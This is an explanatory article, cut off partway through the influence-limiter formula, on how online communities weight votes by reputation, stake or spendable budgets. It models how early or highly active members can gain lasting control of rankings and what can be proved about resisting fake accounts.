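# Ranking systems that weight votes by reputation or earned currency, and how early active users can capture them

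## How votes become a ranking, and what it means to weight them

In many online communities, members vote each other's links, questions or comments up or down, and software ranks the posts by those votes, which determines what people see first. The simplest system is plain voting, in which every account's vote counts the same. Some sites instead give heavier votes to members with a good record or a large holding in the site's currency, or make members earn the votes they cast. Their designers hope to favour good judgement and reduce the effect of fake accounts. The risk is that the members who arrived first, or who take part most, gain a lasting hold over what everyone else reads.

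### From votes to a front page

A site begins by turning votes into a score. Reddit, a large collection of topic forums, allows each account one vote per post. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of a post with 12 up-votes and 4 down-votes, which has a score of 8. Sorting by score alone would keep old favourites at the top forever, so the formula also uses each post's age. If two posts have a score of 8, one from half an hour ago ranks above one from an hour ago.

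Formulas differ in how they trade votes against age. Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, used this one in 2013, before penalties, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013):

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A ten-hour-old story with 101 votes scores about 0.45, so it ranks below a one-hour-old story with 11 votes, which scores about 0.87. The Hacker News FAQ still describes the basic rule as points divided by a power of time, but the site also lists user flags, anti-abuse software and moderators' decisions as factors in a story's rank, so an outsider cannot work out the order from votes and age alone.

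Reddit's formula from the mid-2010s, analyzed in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, adds the logarithm of a post's net votes to a term that is larger for newer posts. A tenfold increase in net votes offsets 12.5 hours of age. On Lobsters, a smaller computing site, the same increase offsets about 22 hours, according to *How the Lobsters front page works* (Raykar, 2026). The logarithm makes the first votes worth far more than later ones. Under the Reddit formula, climbing from 1 net vote to 10 offsets 12.5 hours of age, and the next nine votes offset only three and a half more.

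Lemmy, an open-source forum program, uses a logarithm in its ranking because votes "tend to snowball", as its *about ranking* (2020) puts it. Readers start at the top of a page and many never reach the bottom. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. So a vote lifts a post, the higher place brings more readers, and some of those readers vote for it. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes how a list sorted by past popularity can settle with worse items above better ones, even though each reader leans towards quality, because readers also favour whatever is listed first.

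Few users cast the votes that determine a ranking. About half of the users whom Glenski and colleagues followed voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. These were registered, signed-in volunteers, and visitors as a whole presumably vote even less, since readers without an account cannot vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) likewise estimates that very few of a site's daily visitors vote on what they view. On Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers rate explanatory notes attached to posts, about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). So even when all votes count equally, frequent voters have more influence, and any scheme that gives some members heavier votes starts from that imbalance.

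### Three departures from equal votes

Most alternatives to plain voting rely on reputation points, which a member earns mainly from other people's votes. Many sites call the running total karma. On Hacker News, it is roughly the up-votes on a member's posts minus the down-votes. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, each up-vote on a question earns its author 10 points (*Good Question!*, 2026), so a single click affects both the question's ranking and its author's reputation.

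The mildest departure uses these points to unlock privileges such as voting. Stack Overflow opens commenting, editing and voting to members as their totals rise. Hacker News shows the down arrow on comments only to members above a certain total. For each kind of vote, a member's weight is zero below the required total and one above it, however many more points they have.

A bolder design lets vote weight, the number of points that one vote adds to or takes from an item's score, keep growing as a member earns reputation. The clearest case is LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where members can cast a normal vote or a strong one. The site's table, by jimrandomh and others, sets a strong vote at 1 point for a new member and 16 points for a member with 500,000 karma. TopAnswers, a small question-and-answer site, has a milder version. According to Douglas, a member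 can give each post one star at first, up to two after receiving ten stars in total, and up to three after receiving a hundred. The formula that turns a member's total into a vote weight is the site's weight rule, and its shape strongly affects how the site develops over the years.

Platforms with their own digital currency may weight a member's vote by stake instead of reputation. A stake is the amount of that currency the member has locked in. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) argues that the common one-token-one-vote scheme concentrates power among large holders because it makes influence directly proportional to holdings. Members can also buy a stake without the approval from others that a reputation total requires.

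The remaining design uses spendable votes, which come out of a limited balance that members earn, receive from the site or regain over time. *Slash Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) describes how Slashdot, an early technology site, gave selected readers a few moderation points that expired after three days. Spending a vote on one comment leaves one fewer for the next, which should discourage careless voting. The limited balance also caps how many votes a very active member can cast in a day, whereas giving members heavier votes sets no such limit.

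Sites mix these designs. Slashdot, for example, gave users a budget of moderation points only if their karma was not negative.

### Why weight votes at all

One reason to weight votes is that some members may judge content better than others. Voting is free and requires no knowledge, and people often vote without looking. Glenski and colleagues found that for 73% of the posts their users voted on, the user had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. If some members reliably recognise a correct answer or a careful argument, giving their votes more weight should improve the ranking. The need is greatest when an item is new and has no votes, because somebody's opinion must decide who sees it first. *Community by Design* (2025) proposes using community-specific reputation or stake for this purpose, but acknowledges that doing so creates inequality within the community and a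 barrier to newcomers.

The other reason to weight votes is to defend against fake-account attacks, known as sybil attacks, in which one person votes through many accounts. In plain voting, fifty accounts give the attacker fifty votes. If new accounts have no vote, or a light one, the attacker has to build up each account first, which takes time or money. Weighting by stake protects in a different way, because splitting a holding across fifty accounts leaves its total weight unchanged. Neither defence is complete, since fake accounts can vote for one another to earn reputation, and a rich attacker can buy coins. The problem has become more pressing as software has become better at imitating people. When the revived link-sharing site Digg laid off staff in March 2026, its chief executive partly blamed AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined the site's voting, according to Reuters'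 *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026).

Despite both reasons, some members of sites that weight votes worry about the effects. *revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument), complains that concentrated karma lets "a relatively small number of people" influence which threads and comments are most visible, and that this worsens groupthink.

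### What capture means

A small group has captured a ranking system when it steers the ranking, its power renews itself, and the results differ from what the wider membership would choose or from the results of an independent test of quality. Unequal influence alone is easy to find and is weak evidence of capture.

A hypothetical forum with 100 members shows why the first part is not enough. Ten members are good judges whose votes count for nine points each, and the other ninety cast one-point votes, so a tenth of the members holds half the total weight. Suppose two posts compete for the top place, and members vote independently. Each of the ten picks the better post 80% of the time, and each of the others picks it 55% of the time. The better post then wins about 94% of the time if all votes count equally and about 99% of the time if they are weighted. Concentrating influence in these ten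 members therefore gives readers a better front page.

The advantage depends on the ten judging separately. If they vote as a bloc, they put 90 points behind a single choice, and the other ninety members can at best tie them, and only if they are unanimous. Under plain voting, 51 of the ninety could outvote the same bloc. If the bloc then backs its own members' posts over better ones, the ranking no longer reflects good judgement, but the damage may be temporary. If the forum resets its weights every January according to a test that outsiders mark, a bloc with poor judgement would lose its heavy votes within the year.

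The group of ten keeps its advantage if the votes its members receive add to their own voting weight. Suppose the forum credits each author with the full weight of every vote received. When nine of the ten up-vote a post by the tenth, its author gains 81 reputation points, as many as 81 ordinary members could give. Those points maintain the group's voting weight. A newcomer who writes equally well, but whose readers are mostly other newcomers, falls behind.

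Engineers who design reputation systems know this loop. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a design for a shared digital ledger, gives the computers that check the ledger a better chance of proposing new entries if they have a higher reputation, and proposing entries earns them more reputation. The paper warns that rewarding only proposers would entrench "an early-rich set", so the design also awards some reputation for routine checking, which new computers can do from the start. Forums differ from ledgers, but they can use the same remedy by giving newcomers a way to earn standing that does not depend on the people who already have it.

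The third part of the definition causes the most trouble in practice because its two standards, the majority's choice and an independent test, can disagree. Designers weight votes so that the ranking will differ from a plain count, and the design is working if the different ranking does better on an independent test, such as whether an answer about a programming error works. Comments about ethics have no such test, so nobody can tell whether the voters with more weight have better judgment or just different preferences. In that case, the wider membership's preference may be the only standard available, though it is a weak one.

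### Two ways of being early

People who complain that early users run a site may mean either of two things. Early-member advantage is the reputation or weight a member gains from having joined sooner, apart from skill or effort. If two members write equally good posts at the same rate, but one joined five years earlier, the newer member's total may never match the older member's. Early-vote advantage is the extra effect that votes cast soon after an item appears have on that item's final score, whoever casts them. Even an account opened yesterday has this advantage if its owner votes on a post soon after it goes up.

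When all votes have equal weight, reputation doesn't make a vote count for more, but early votes can still have more influence on the ranking. Lobsters gives every member's vote the same weight, yet Raykar, who studied its code, concluded that early up-votes can easily put a post on the front page and that one person's participation "can be worth a lot".

A weighted site can give extra influence to both early votes and entrenched members, and the two effects multiply. If the Reddit formula counted the invented forum's weighted votes, an ordinary member's up-vote on a post with 1 point would be worth about 3.8 hours of freshness, and a nine-point vote would be worth 12.5 hours. On a post with 100 points, the same votes would be worth about 3 minutes and 28 minutes. A member with a nine-point vote who checks the site every hour therefore has far more say than one with the same weight who reads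 the week's best posts on a Sunday. Early votes can badly distort a ranking even when entrenched members don't cast them, and a fix for one problem, such as hiding scores for the first few hours, may do nothing for the other.

### What different evidence can show

Researchers use models and proofs to work out what must follow from a weight rule and some assumptions about how people vote. These are the best tools for studying self-renewal because they can show a rule's effects over decades, but their conclusions hold only as far as real members behave like the ones in the model. Experiments can show cause and effect. For example, a researcher can measure how an early vote changes the final score by adding an up-vote to some posts at random and leaving comparable posts alone. However, few experiments last long enough for researchers to watch an elite form.

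Site records cover long periods and make concentration easy to measure. Early-member advantage is much harder to isolate, because the first people to join a site are often the keenest and most expert, and they might have risen just as far had they joined later. Tests on past ratings apply a different weight rule to votes already cast and compare the rankings. Where an outside measure of quality exists, the comparison gives direct evidence of departure from good judgement. But the votes stay fixed, and members might have voted differently under the new rule. Members' testimony can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a newcomer's decision to stop posting or a veteran's reluctance to use a heavy vote, but it comes mostly from people who stayed and cared enough to write.

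## Theory: how weight rules favour members who came first

A weight rule can give early members a lasting advantage even when later members write just as well and post just as often. This depends mainly on how steeply vote weight rises with reputation points. Simple algebra shows which rules let newcomers catch up.

### How steeply weight rises

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) use the same stepped rule for strong votes, which members cast by holding the button down. Both jimrandomh, for LessWrong, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* give these values:

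| Karma | Strong vote | Karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

A normal vote is worth 1 point for members with less than 1,000 karma and 2 points for everyone else. Above 100 karma, each further point on the strong vote requires between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much karma as the level before. The rule is therefore roughly logarithmic, so multiplying a member's karma adds only a few points to the vote. The first 1,000 karma raises a strong vote from 1 point to 6, and the remaining ten points require another 499,000 karma. The table therefore separates newcomers from established members far more sharply than established members from veterans.

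Other rules are easier to write as a formula. If k is a member's reputation points and w is the weight of one vote, then

w = c · k^g

where c is a constant and the exponent g sets the steepness. Plain voting has g = 0, because weight ignores points altogether. A proportional rule has g = 1, so ten times the points brings ten times the weight. One-token-one-vote schemes work this way, and so does Steemit, a blogging site where votes can also enlarge the holding that gives them weight. A rule with g above 1 is faster than proportional. With g = 2, ten times the points brings a hundred times the weight.

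An exponent of g = 0.2 approximates the forums' whole table fairly well, although the exponent falls as karma rises. Between 10 and 1,000 karma, weight triples while karma grows a hundredfold, so g is about 0.24. It is about 0.18 between 1,000 and 10,000 karma, and about 0.15 above that.

### Weight that depends on who endorsed you

Some rules take into account who voted for a member as well as how many votes the member received. The best-known is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Computers on such a network rate one another after each download, and a good rating counts for more if it comes from a computer that others have rated well. The same method works for people who vote on one another's posts.

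Let s_ij be person i's up-votes for person j minus their down-votes. The share of i's trust that goes to j is

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) ÷ (the sum of max(s_ij, 0) over everyone i has voted on)

and j's score is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the score of the person giving it:

t_j = c_1j · t_1 + c_2j · t_2 + … + c_nj · t_n

Because the formula turns negative totals into zeros, it treats someone whom i dislikes in the same way as a stranger.

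Suppose Ana has up-voted Ben three times and Cleo once, Ben has up-voted Ana twice, and Cleo has up-voted each of the others once. A plain count puts Ben first with four up-votes, Ana second with three and Cleo last with one. Under EigenTrust, Ana gives 0.75 of her trust to Ben and 0.25 to Cleo, Ben gives all of his to Ana, and Cleo splits hers equally. That makes three equations:

- Ana = Ben + 0.5 × Cleo
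- Ben = 0.75 × Ana + 0.5 × Cleo
- Cleo = 0.25 × Ana

Everyone starts with a score of one third, and the software feeds each round's scores into the next. After one round Ana has 0.50, Ben 0.42 and Cleo 0.08. The scores soon settle at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. Ana overtakes Ben because he has a high score himself and gives her everything.

This version has a weakness. A clique whose members vote only for one another takes in trust from outside and never passes any back. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed fraction a of all trust for a list of pre-trusted members:

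t_j = (1 − a) · (c_1j · t_1 + … + c_nj · t_n) + a · p_j

Here p_j is j's share of the reserved trust, which is zero for anyone not on the list. The paper calls the list essential and suggests that the first few computers to join are often suitable for it, since designers and early users have little reason to wreck their own network.

Under that suggestion, the formula itself gives early members an advantage. If a is 0.2 and Ana is the only pre-trusted member, the scores become 0.53 for Ana, 0.36 for Ben and 0.11 for Cleo. If Cleo is the only pre-trusted member instead, they become 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Cleo's score more than doubles although nobody has changed a vote. The effect may be milder in practice. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, pre-trusted computers had above-average scores but rarely the highest.

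In 2017, the team that relaunched LessWrong proposed a similar system, "Eigenkarma", in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. A member's vote weight would depend on how many trustworthy members had up-voted that member. The site ended up using the rules in the table above instead. A later prototype, also called EigenKarma, drops the site-wide score and calculates karma separately for each reader. The reader's own votes determine whom they trust, and some of that trust passes on to the people those members trust. This is much like making the reader the only member on the pre-trusted list, so the two sets of scores above are roughly what Ana and Cleo would each see.

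With personal scores, a clique cannot reach readers who trust none of its members, however often those members up-vote each other. But a newcomer whom nobody has voted for is invisible to everyone. A site that wants one front page for all visitors must also choose whose viewpoint to use, and this will often be that of its founders or core team.

### A head start in a simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A member's reputation points grow at the rate

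dk/dt = a · k^g

where a stands for how many votes the member attracts and is the same for everyone. (It has nothing to do with the a in EigenTrust.) The factor k^g is the weight of those votes. It rises with the author's own points because, in this model, the author's supporters gain standing at the same pace as the author. Two members write equally well and equally often, but one joined T = 5 months before the other.

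With a proportional rule (g = 1), points grow exponentially. If they double every five months, the early member has twice the newcomer's points when the newcomer arrives, and that ratio stays the same in month 100 and for as long as both keep earning points.

When g is below 1, the ratio falls towards 1. Counting time t from the early member's arrival, and starting both members from almost nothing, the ratio of their points is

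(t ÷ (t − T))^(1/(1 − g))

With g = 0.5, the ratio is 4 in month 10 and 1.11 in month 100. The gap in points can still widen. If a = 2, each member's points equal the square of their months on the site, so the earlier member has 100 points to the newcomer's 25 in month 10, and 10,000 to 9,025 in month 100. The gap grows from 75 to 975, which would make the newcomer seem to be falling further behind on a leaderboard. However, the ratio is what matters for vote weight under such a rule.

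Catching up can still be slow. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to T, so if an advantage from a five-month head start falls to 1.11 by month 100, the advantage from a five-year head start takes 100 years to fall as far. On a ten-year-old forum, a member who joined five years late is only where a member who joined five months late would be at month 10.

When g is above 1, the leader pulls further ahead. If g = 2, a = 0.1 and each member starts with one point, the early member has 2 points when the newcomer joins in month 5. In month 9, the early member has 10 points and the newcomer has 1.7. The formula gives the early member an infinite total in month 10, which is impossible on a real site, but the newcomer's votes stop mattering long before then.

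In *Aggregating partial, local evaluations to achieve global ranking*, Laureti, Moret and Zhang found the same threshold in a related problem. In their model, people rate items one at a time, and an item's chance of being rated next grows with its past number of ratings raised to a power α. When α was below 1, simulations with 500 items recovered the true order of quality. When α was above 1, some items never received a rating, so no amount of further voting could correct the ranking. At exactly 1, rating every item would take forever. Past ratings affect which items get attention in this model, but every rating counts equally, so the result supports the threshold in general but doesn't test any forum's weight rule. The threshold drops from 1 to 0.5 when people only compare pairs of items, so a site can do worse than expected.

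Lock-in can also come from the way a site uses its scores. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 well-behaved computers that always downloaded from the most trusted source available. The leader's successful uploads raised its trust score, which brought it more downloads, and it was on course to supply nearly every file it could. A different computer led in each run, which suggests that early luck decided the winner. The researchers then had the software choose sources at random, with chances proportional to trust, and reserved a 10% chance for computers with no trust. The busiest computer now supplied only 8% of downloads, and the network blocked bad files just as well. A forum could copy this by giving some front-page places to new members' posts.

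### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that members with more weight get votes from supporters with more weight. Casting a heavy vote earns a member points only indirectly, when the people who benefit from it gain weight and vote back, either by arrangement or because people who joined around the same time like the same things. If the votes each member receives come from a random sample of the whole forum, everyone receives votes of the same average weight and the feedback loop disappears.

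In that case weighting can even help latecomers, because the average vote gets heavier as members accumulate karma. *Revisiting the karma system* criticises this inflation for favouring recent posts. Suppose the average vote is worth 1 point for a forum's first five years and 2 points for the next five. A founding member who attracts 100 votes a year ends up with 1,500 points, and an equally good member who joined halfway through has 1,000. With one-point votes throughout, they would have 1,000 and 500, so the founder would have twice as many points instead of one and a half times as many. Real forums presumably lie somewhere between random voting and voting by cohort, and we can't tell where from the formula alone.

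The other large assumption is equal quality. Laureti and colleagues relaxed it in their version and found that the rate at which an item gains attention is proportional to its quality raised to the power 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, an item twice as good receives four times the attention. In the reputation model, a member who attracts twice as many votes ends up with four times the points when g = 0.5. A steeper rule therefore magnifies the advantage of merit, along with the advantages of posting often and having a friendly audience.

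### What decay changes

Decay removes a fraction of everyone's points at regular intervals. With a decay rate d, the model becomes

dk/dt = a · k^g − d · k

Under a proportional rule, decay doesn't help newcomers catch up. It takes the same fraction from the early member and the newcomer, so the ratio between them stays as it was when decay began. If decay had applied from the forum's first day, the early member would have had a smaller lead when the newcomer joined, but that lead would be just as permanent.

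When g is below 1, decay evens out the points of active members. Each member's points rise until new votes only replace what decay removes. That level is (a/d)^(1/(1 − g)), regardless of when the member joined. With g = 0.5, a = 2 and a decay rate d of 10% a month, it is 400 points. By month 100 both members are within eight points of that level, and the gap between them is about 1.5 points, compared with 975 without decay. If an early member stops posting, their points fall towards zero.

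The most active members keep their advantage under decay. A member who attracts twice as many votes settles at 1,600 points instead of 400, and must keep attracting votes at that rate to stay there. Decay thus moves influence from early members to constantly active ones, though on many forums these will be largely the same people.

When g is above 1, decay creates a threshold at (d/a)^(1/(g − 1)) points. Members above it keep gaining points, and members below it lose them. A site that adds decay after its founders have passed the threshold would protect them from competition.

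Karma totals on LessWrong and the EA Forum do not decay, as a commenter on the EA Forum's plans pointed out in 2018. The sites instead limit early members' advantage by making vote weight rise slowly with karma.

### Does a majority's lead compound?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, proposed the weighted system in 2018. Its *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* argued that people who have contributed should be better able to signal good content than new users. It acknowledged the risk of "a tyranny of a few users", but expected the variety of views among high-karma members to prevent it. At the time, no member's strong vote would have been worth more than 8 points.

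One member objected in the comments that an initial variety of viewpoints might not last. If viewpoint X has 50% of the weight among top posters, Y has 30% and Z has 20%, X's supporters keep increasing its lead by voting for one another, and Z's share shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind. The member also asked what a 16-fold difference would achieve that a twofold or fourfold one wouldn't.

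The reply was that near-logarithmic weights make the effect minor. If each level of the table has half as many members as the level below, the average strong vote is worth only 2 points. If members at higher levels are also proportionally more active, the average vote cast is worth 3. A member with about 5,000 karma, near the top at the time, would need a hundred times as many points to reach the maximum vote weight. Even if each vote brought in two or three points, the member would need 30 to 50 times as much engagement as they had received over several years.

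This arithmetic is correct, but a forum-wide average doesn't show whether one camp gains on another. The head-start model can show this if the objector's percentages are taken as shares of the membership and people vote only for their own camp. In the long run, each camp's share of total vote weight is then proportional to its size raised to the power 1/(1 − g). The table compares those shares with the early member's lead for a five-month head start.

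| Exponent g | Early member's points relative to newcomer's, month 10 | Same, month 100 | Weight of X (50% of members) | Weight of Z (20% of members) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain voting) | 2.0 | 1.05 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 (close to the forums' table) | 2.4 | 1.07 | 54% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.11 | 66% | 11% |
| 1 (proportional) | constant | constant | tends to 100% | tends to 0% |

The objector was right that a lead compounds, but the effect is small, as the reply said. Under a rule as flat as the forums' table, the compounding soon stops, and the smallest camp loses about three percentage points. The effect on individuals is also modest. In month 10, a member with 2.4 times the newcomer's points has only about 1.2 times the vote weight.

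The objection is very serious under proportional weights, because the larger camp starts ahead and also grows faster. In the comments on *Poll* (Howard, 2025), which discusses the same system, Knight Lee considers factions of 67 and 33 people who vote only for their own side. Under a proportional rule, the larger faction's karma goes from about 4 times the smaller's to 8 times and then 16 times in successive rounds. Knight Lee proposes basing a member's vote weight on the number of different people who have up-voted that member, minus the number who have down-voted them. Heavy votes would still affect the ranking, but they could no longer create more heavy votes, whatever the exponent. A faction with more people would still have more weight per head.

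The reply is weaker on matters outside the model. *revisiting the karma system*, written four years later, points out that many comments get few votes, so one or two strong votes can decide how they look to a reader skimming the page. After fewer than a dozen top-level posts, its author had a strong vote worth 5 points and was close to 6. Vote weight levels off at the top of the table but rises steeply at the bottom, where newcomers are. On a comment with three votes, a single 9-point down-vote can outweigh the other two, even if the forum-wide average is 2 or 3 points.

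Down-votes can also hurt a minority more than the exponent does, because they lower a post's rank and reduce its author's future voting weight. If the other 80% of members consistently down-voted Z's posts, Z's members would never accumulate karma, even if all votes counted equally. They might also leave, which the model leaves out because it holds the camps' sizes fixed. A minority that shrinks this way loses influence under every weight rule.

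Nobody in the 2018 thread had data on any of this. About a year later, another commenter on CEA's announcement asked whether there were plans to evaluate the system. The answer was based on one person's memory of recent complaints, not on an analysis of votes.

### Heavy votes and frequent votes

A member's influence on a ranking is the weight of each vote multiplied by the number of votes cast. Weight tables leave out the number of votes, which varies at least as much as weight on forums with strong votes.

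Members who use strong votes freely can have more influence than veterans who rarely use them. In the comments on LessWrong's *Vote strength*, one member who checked six weeks of their own voting reported using strong votes on no more than 1 or 2% of comments. If a veteran with 10,000 karma votes on 100 comments, using two strong votes worth 9 points each and 98 normal votes worth 2 each, the total is 214 points. A member with 100 karma, whose strong votes are worth 3 points, reaches 300 by using one on every comment. The newer member has 40% more influence despite having a third of the veteran's strong-vote weight. Jason, a commenter on Howard's poll whose own strong vote is worth 9 points, also observes that people can in effect appoint themselves to greater power this way, and he finds that more worrying than the weights themselves. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*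 objects that strong votes reward people who express their opinions forcefully over those who use them sparingly.

If the veteran also used a strong vote every time, the total would be 900 points. The veteran's voting habits can therefore change their influence by a factor of more than four, while going from 100 to 10,000 karma triples the weight of a strong vote. Veterans' restraint in using strong votes may limit their power more than the table does, and a weight rule can't guarantee that restraint.

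Members who take part more also tend to have heavier votes, because they earn more karma. In the model with g = 0.2, a member who writes and votes twice as often ends up with 2.4 times the influence, compared with twice the influence under plain voting. Most of the advantage therefore comes from activity, so abolishing weights won't solve the problem of domination by a site's most active members.

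A limit on votes would address the problem more directly. In *LW Update 2018-07-01*, LessWrong's developers wrote that they would probably reduce the power of a member's strong votes the more the member used them, although the published table contains no such rule. EigenTrust has such a limit. Each person distributes one unit of trust, multiplied by their own score, so someone who casts a thousand votes passes on no more than someone with the same score who casts two. This protects the calculation of reputation, but a site that then ranks posts by adding up weighted votes would have to limit those votes separately.

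### Two designs from 2026

Recent designs try to limit early advantage by replacing lifetime totals with bounded scores. In *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, each period's score combines a member's previous score with an average of the ratings received since then, giving more weight to raters with a higher reputation. In the paper's example, the old score has a weight of 0.8, so after 20 periods of activity only about 1% of the original score remains. Unlike a running total, the score doesn't rise with length of service alone. However, established members keep an indirect advantage because their ratings count for more in everyone else's scores.

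Inactive members' scores drift towards a default value. With a default of 0.5, someone who leaves with a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.7 after three periods and 0.54 after ten. A member with a bad reputation can likewise recover by staying away. The design also includes reputation from outside sources. In one example, an outside score, such as the result of an identity check, has a weight of 0.2. When it rises from 0.5 to 1, the member's overall score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without any activity on the site. This lets newcomers gain reputation without depending on existing members, but it could equally carry over an advantage that someone gained by being early elsewhere.

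The evidence for the design is two small synthetic examples that follow a single account. In one, the effect of a burst of good ratings faded in about 15 periods. The paper leaves simulations of stability and resistance to manipulation for later work, so the design's effect on a community with early and late members is unknown.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, went further and simulated a whole community. The design is for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, and it combines several of the devices above. An agent's local score is its share of good outcomes,

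r = α ÷ (α + β)

where α counts successes, β counts failures and both start at 1. Vote weight is a mixture of r and an EigenTrust score, with a floor and a cap. Newcomers vote at the minimum weight and can't review contributions until they have enough interactions behind them. A higher tier can formally dispute accepted items.

Because r is a proportion, an agent with α = 900 and β = 100 has the same local score, 0.9, as one with α = 9 and β = 1. This is the main limit on early advantage. Decay has less effect because it shrinks α and β by the same factor, which leaves r unchanged. An agent with α = 90 and β = 10 that is inactive until they have fallen to 9 and 1 still scores 0.9, though one more failure would now lower its score to 0.82 instead of 0.89. The local part of the weight formula depends on r and not on the amount of evidence behind it, so an early agent that returns after an absence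 keeps that part of its weight. This weakens Johnson's argument that decay stops early entrants from building up unbounded advantages because inactive agents lose effective influence.

In the simulation, 100 agents judged 1,000 items of known quality over 500 rounds, and Johnson repeated it 30 times for each set-up. With 40% of agents honest, 82.6% of the items that the full system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under an unweighted majority vote. With only 25% honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Removing reputation weights from the full system lowered its figure by 3.2 percentage points with 40% honest and by 6.9 with 25% honest. Letting agents see one another's votes before voting lowered it by 8.2 and 8.6 points. Secret voting therefore helped more than weighting did, and a site with unweighted votes can also adopt it.

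Reputation was no more concentrated under the full system than under majority voting. In the milder case, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one agent holds everything, was about 0.11 for both. The simulation couldn't have detected an early-member advantage, however, because all 100 agents were present from the start. Johnson also did not test how the results depend on the decay rate.

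The simulated agents gained reputation mainly by voting with the weighted majority, with some random error added, and lost it heavily if they had approved an item that a later dispute overturned. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the system is circular, because the conclusion that honest agents will keep most of the weight depends on the assumption that they already hold it. A dishonest minority with a large enough initial advantage could prevent the system from ever correcting itself, because its votes would largely determine which answers count as right and its members would earn reputation for agreeing with those answers. Preventing this requires a measure of accuracy that does not come from the weighted vote.

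## Theory: what can be proved about resisting fake accounts and biased raters

A site can weight votes by each voter's past accuracy instead of by the points they have collected. Computer scientists have proved that some rules of this kind cap the harm a manipulator can do with any voting strategy. This protection has a downside, much of which falls on honest newcomers.

### Why a site can't treat all accounts alike

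Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist fake accounts. A symmetric rule computes scores only from the pattern of who trusts whom, so swapping two accounts' places in that pattern only swaps their scores. EigenTrust is symmetric without its list of pre-trusted members.

Such rules fail because an attacker can copy the voting network with fake accounts. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Cleo had the lowest score. Suppose Cleo opens three new accounts and makes them vote for one another as the real Ana, Ben and Cleo do. The site now contains two identical groups of three, so a symmetric formula must give the fake Ana the same score as the real one. Cleo now controls an account that ties for first place, without a vote from anyone else. According to *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016), symmetric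 rules remain open to attack even if the attacker can add only one account.

This result doesn't apply to a rule that gives every account the same score, as plain voting in effect does. Fake accounts can't raise anyone's score under plain voting, but an attacker doesn't need them to, because each one casts a full vote.

The rules that resist fake accounts measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as a founder. One of them, max-flow, treats each member's trust in another as a pipe of limited width. A member's score is the most water that can flow to them from the founder. Water can reach an attacker's fake accounts only through pipes from other members to the attacker, so no fake account can score higher than the attacker could alone.

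The attacker can still gain rank by lowering other members' scores. Suppose the founder trusts Max with 2 units and Ben with 1, and Max trusts Ben with 2. Ben then scores 3 and Max scores 2. If Max stops trusting Ben, Ben falls to 1 and Max moves ahead. PathRank, another rule Loiseau lists, prevents this as well. It ranks members by their shortest chain of trust from the founder, and anyone whose shortest chain runs through Max already ranks below Max. Both rules, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted list, favour the people the site trusts first.

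Protecting the rank of each account doesn't limit the total weight of an attacker's accounts, which matters more when a site adds up votes. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) studies rules that weight raters by their friendship links to the reader. Suppose a reader has two friends who rate restaurants, and both are friends with a third rater, who might be a separate person or a second account belonging to either friend. A rule under which nobody gains total weight from extra accounts must therefore give the third rater no weight. In real networks almost every rater is in that position, so the rule would discard nearly all ratings. Iolaus instead makes a weaker guarantee, that an attacker's accounts together can have no more weight than the number of friendship links connecting them to other people's accounts, however many accounts there are. This helps only if honest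 people are careful about whom they accept as friends.

When accounts are easy to create, a member with a bad record can also abandon the account and open another, so a site that trusts new accounts gives every offender a fresh start. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a result by Friedman and Resnick that sites must therefore distrust newcomers, which is inefficient, unless accounts are free but members can't replace them. So open registration gives early members some advantage that changing the weight rule won't remove.

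### The influence limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) presents a rule under which raters earn influence by being accurate. The system predicts whether a reader, or a group of people who all see the same recommendations, will like an item. Raters give their opinions one after another, and each opinion can move the prediction. The reader or group later tries the item and reports a verdict.

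Let q be the current prediction, expressed as the probability that the item is good. Let r be the prediction the system would make if it took the next rater's opinion at full strength, and let R be that rater's reputation. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rule has three steps:

1. Set the rater's influence: β = min(1, R)
2. Move the prediction: new q = (1 − β) · q + β · r
3. After the reader's verdict, update the reputation: new R = R + β · (E(q) − E(r))

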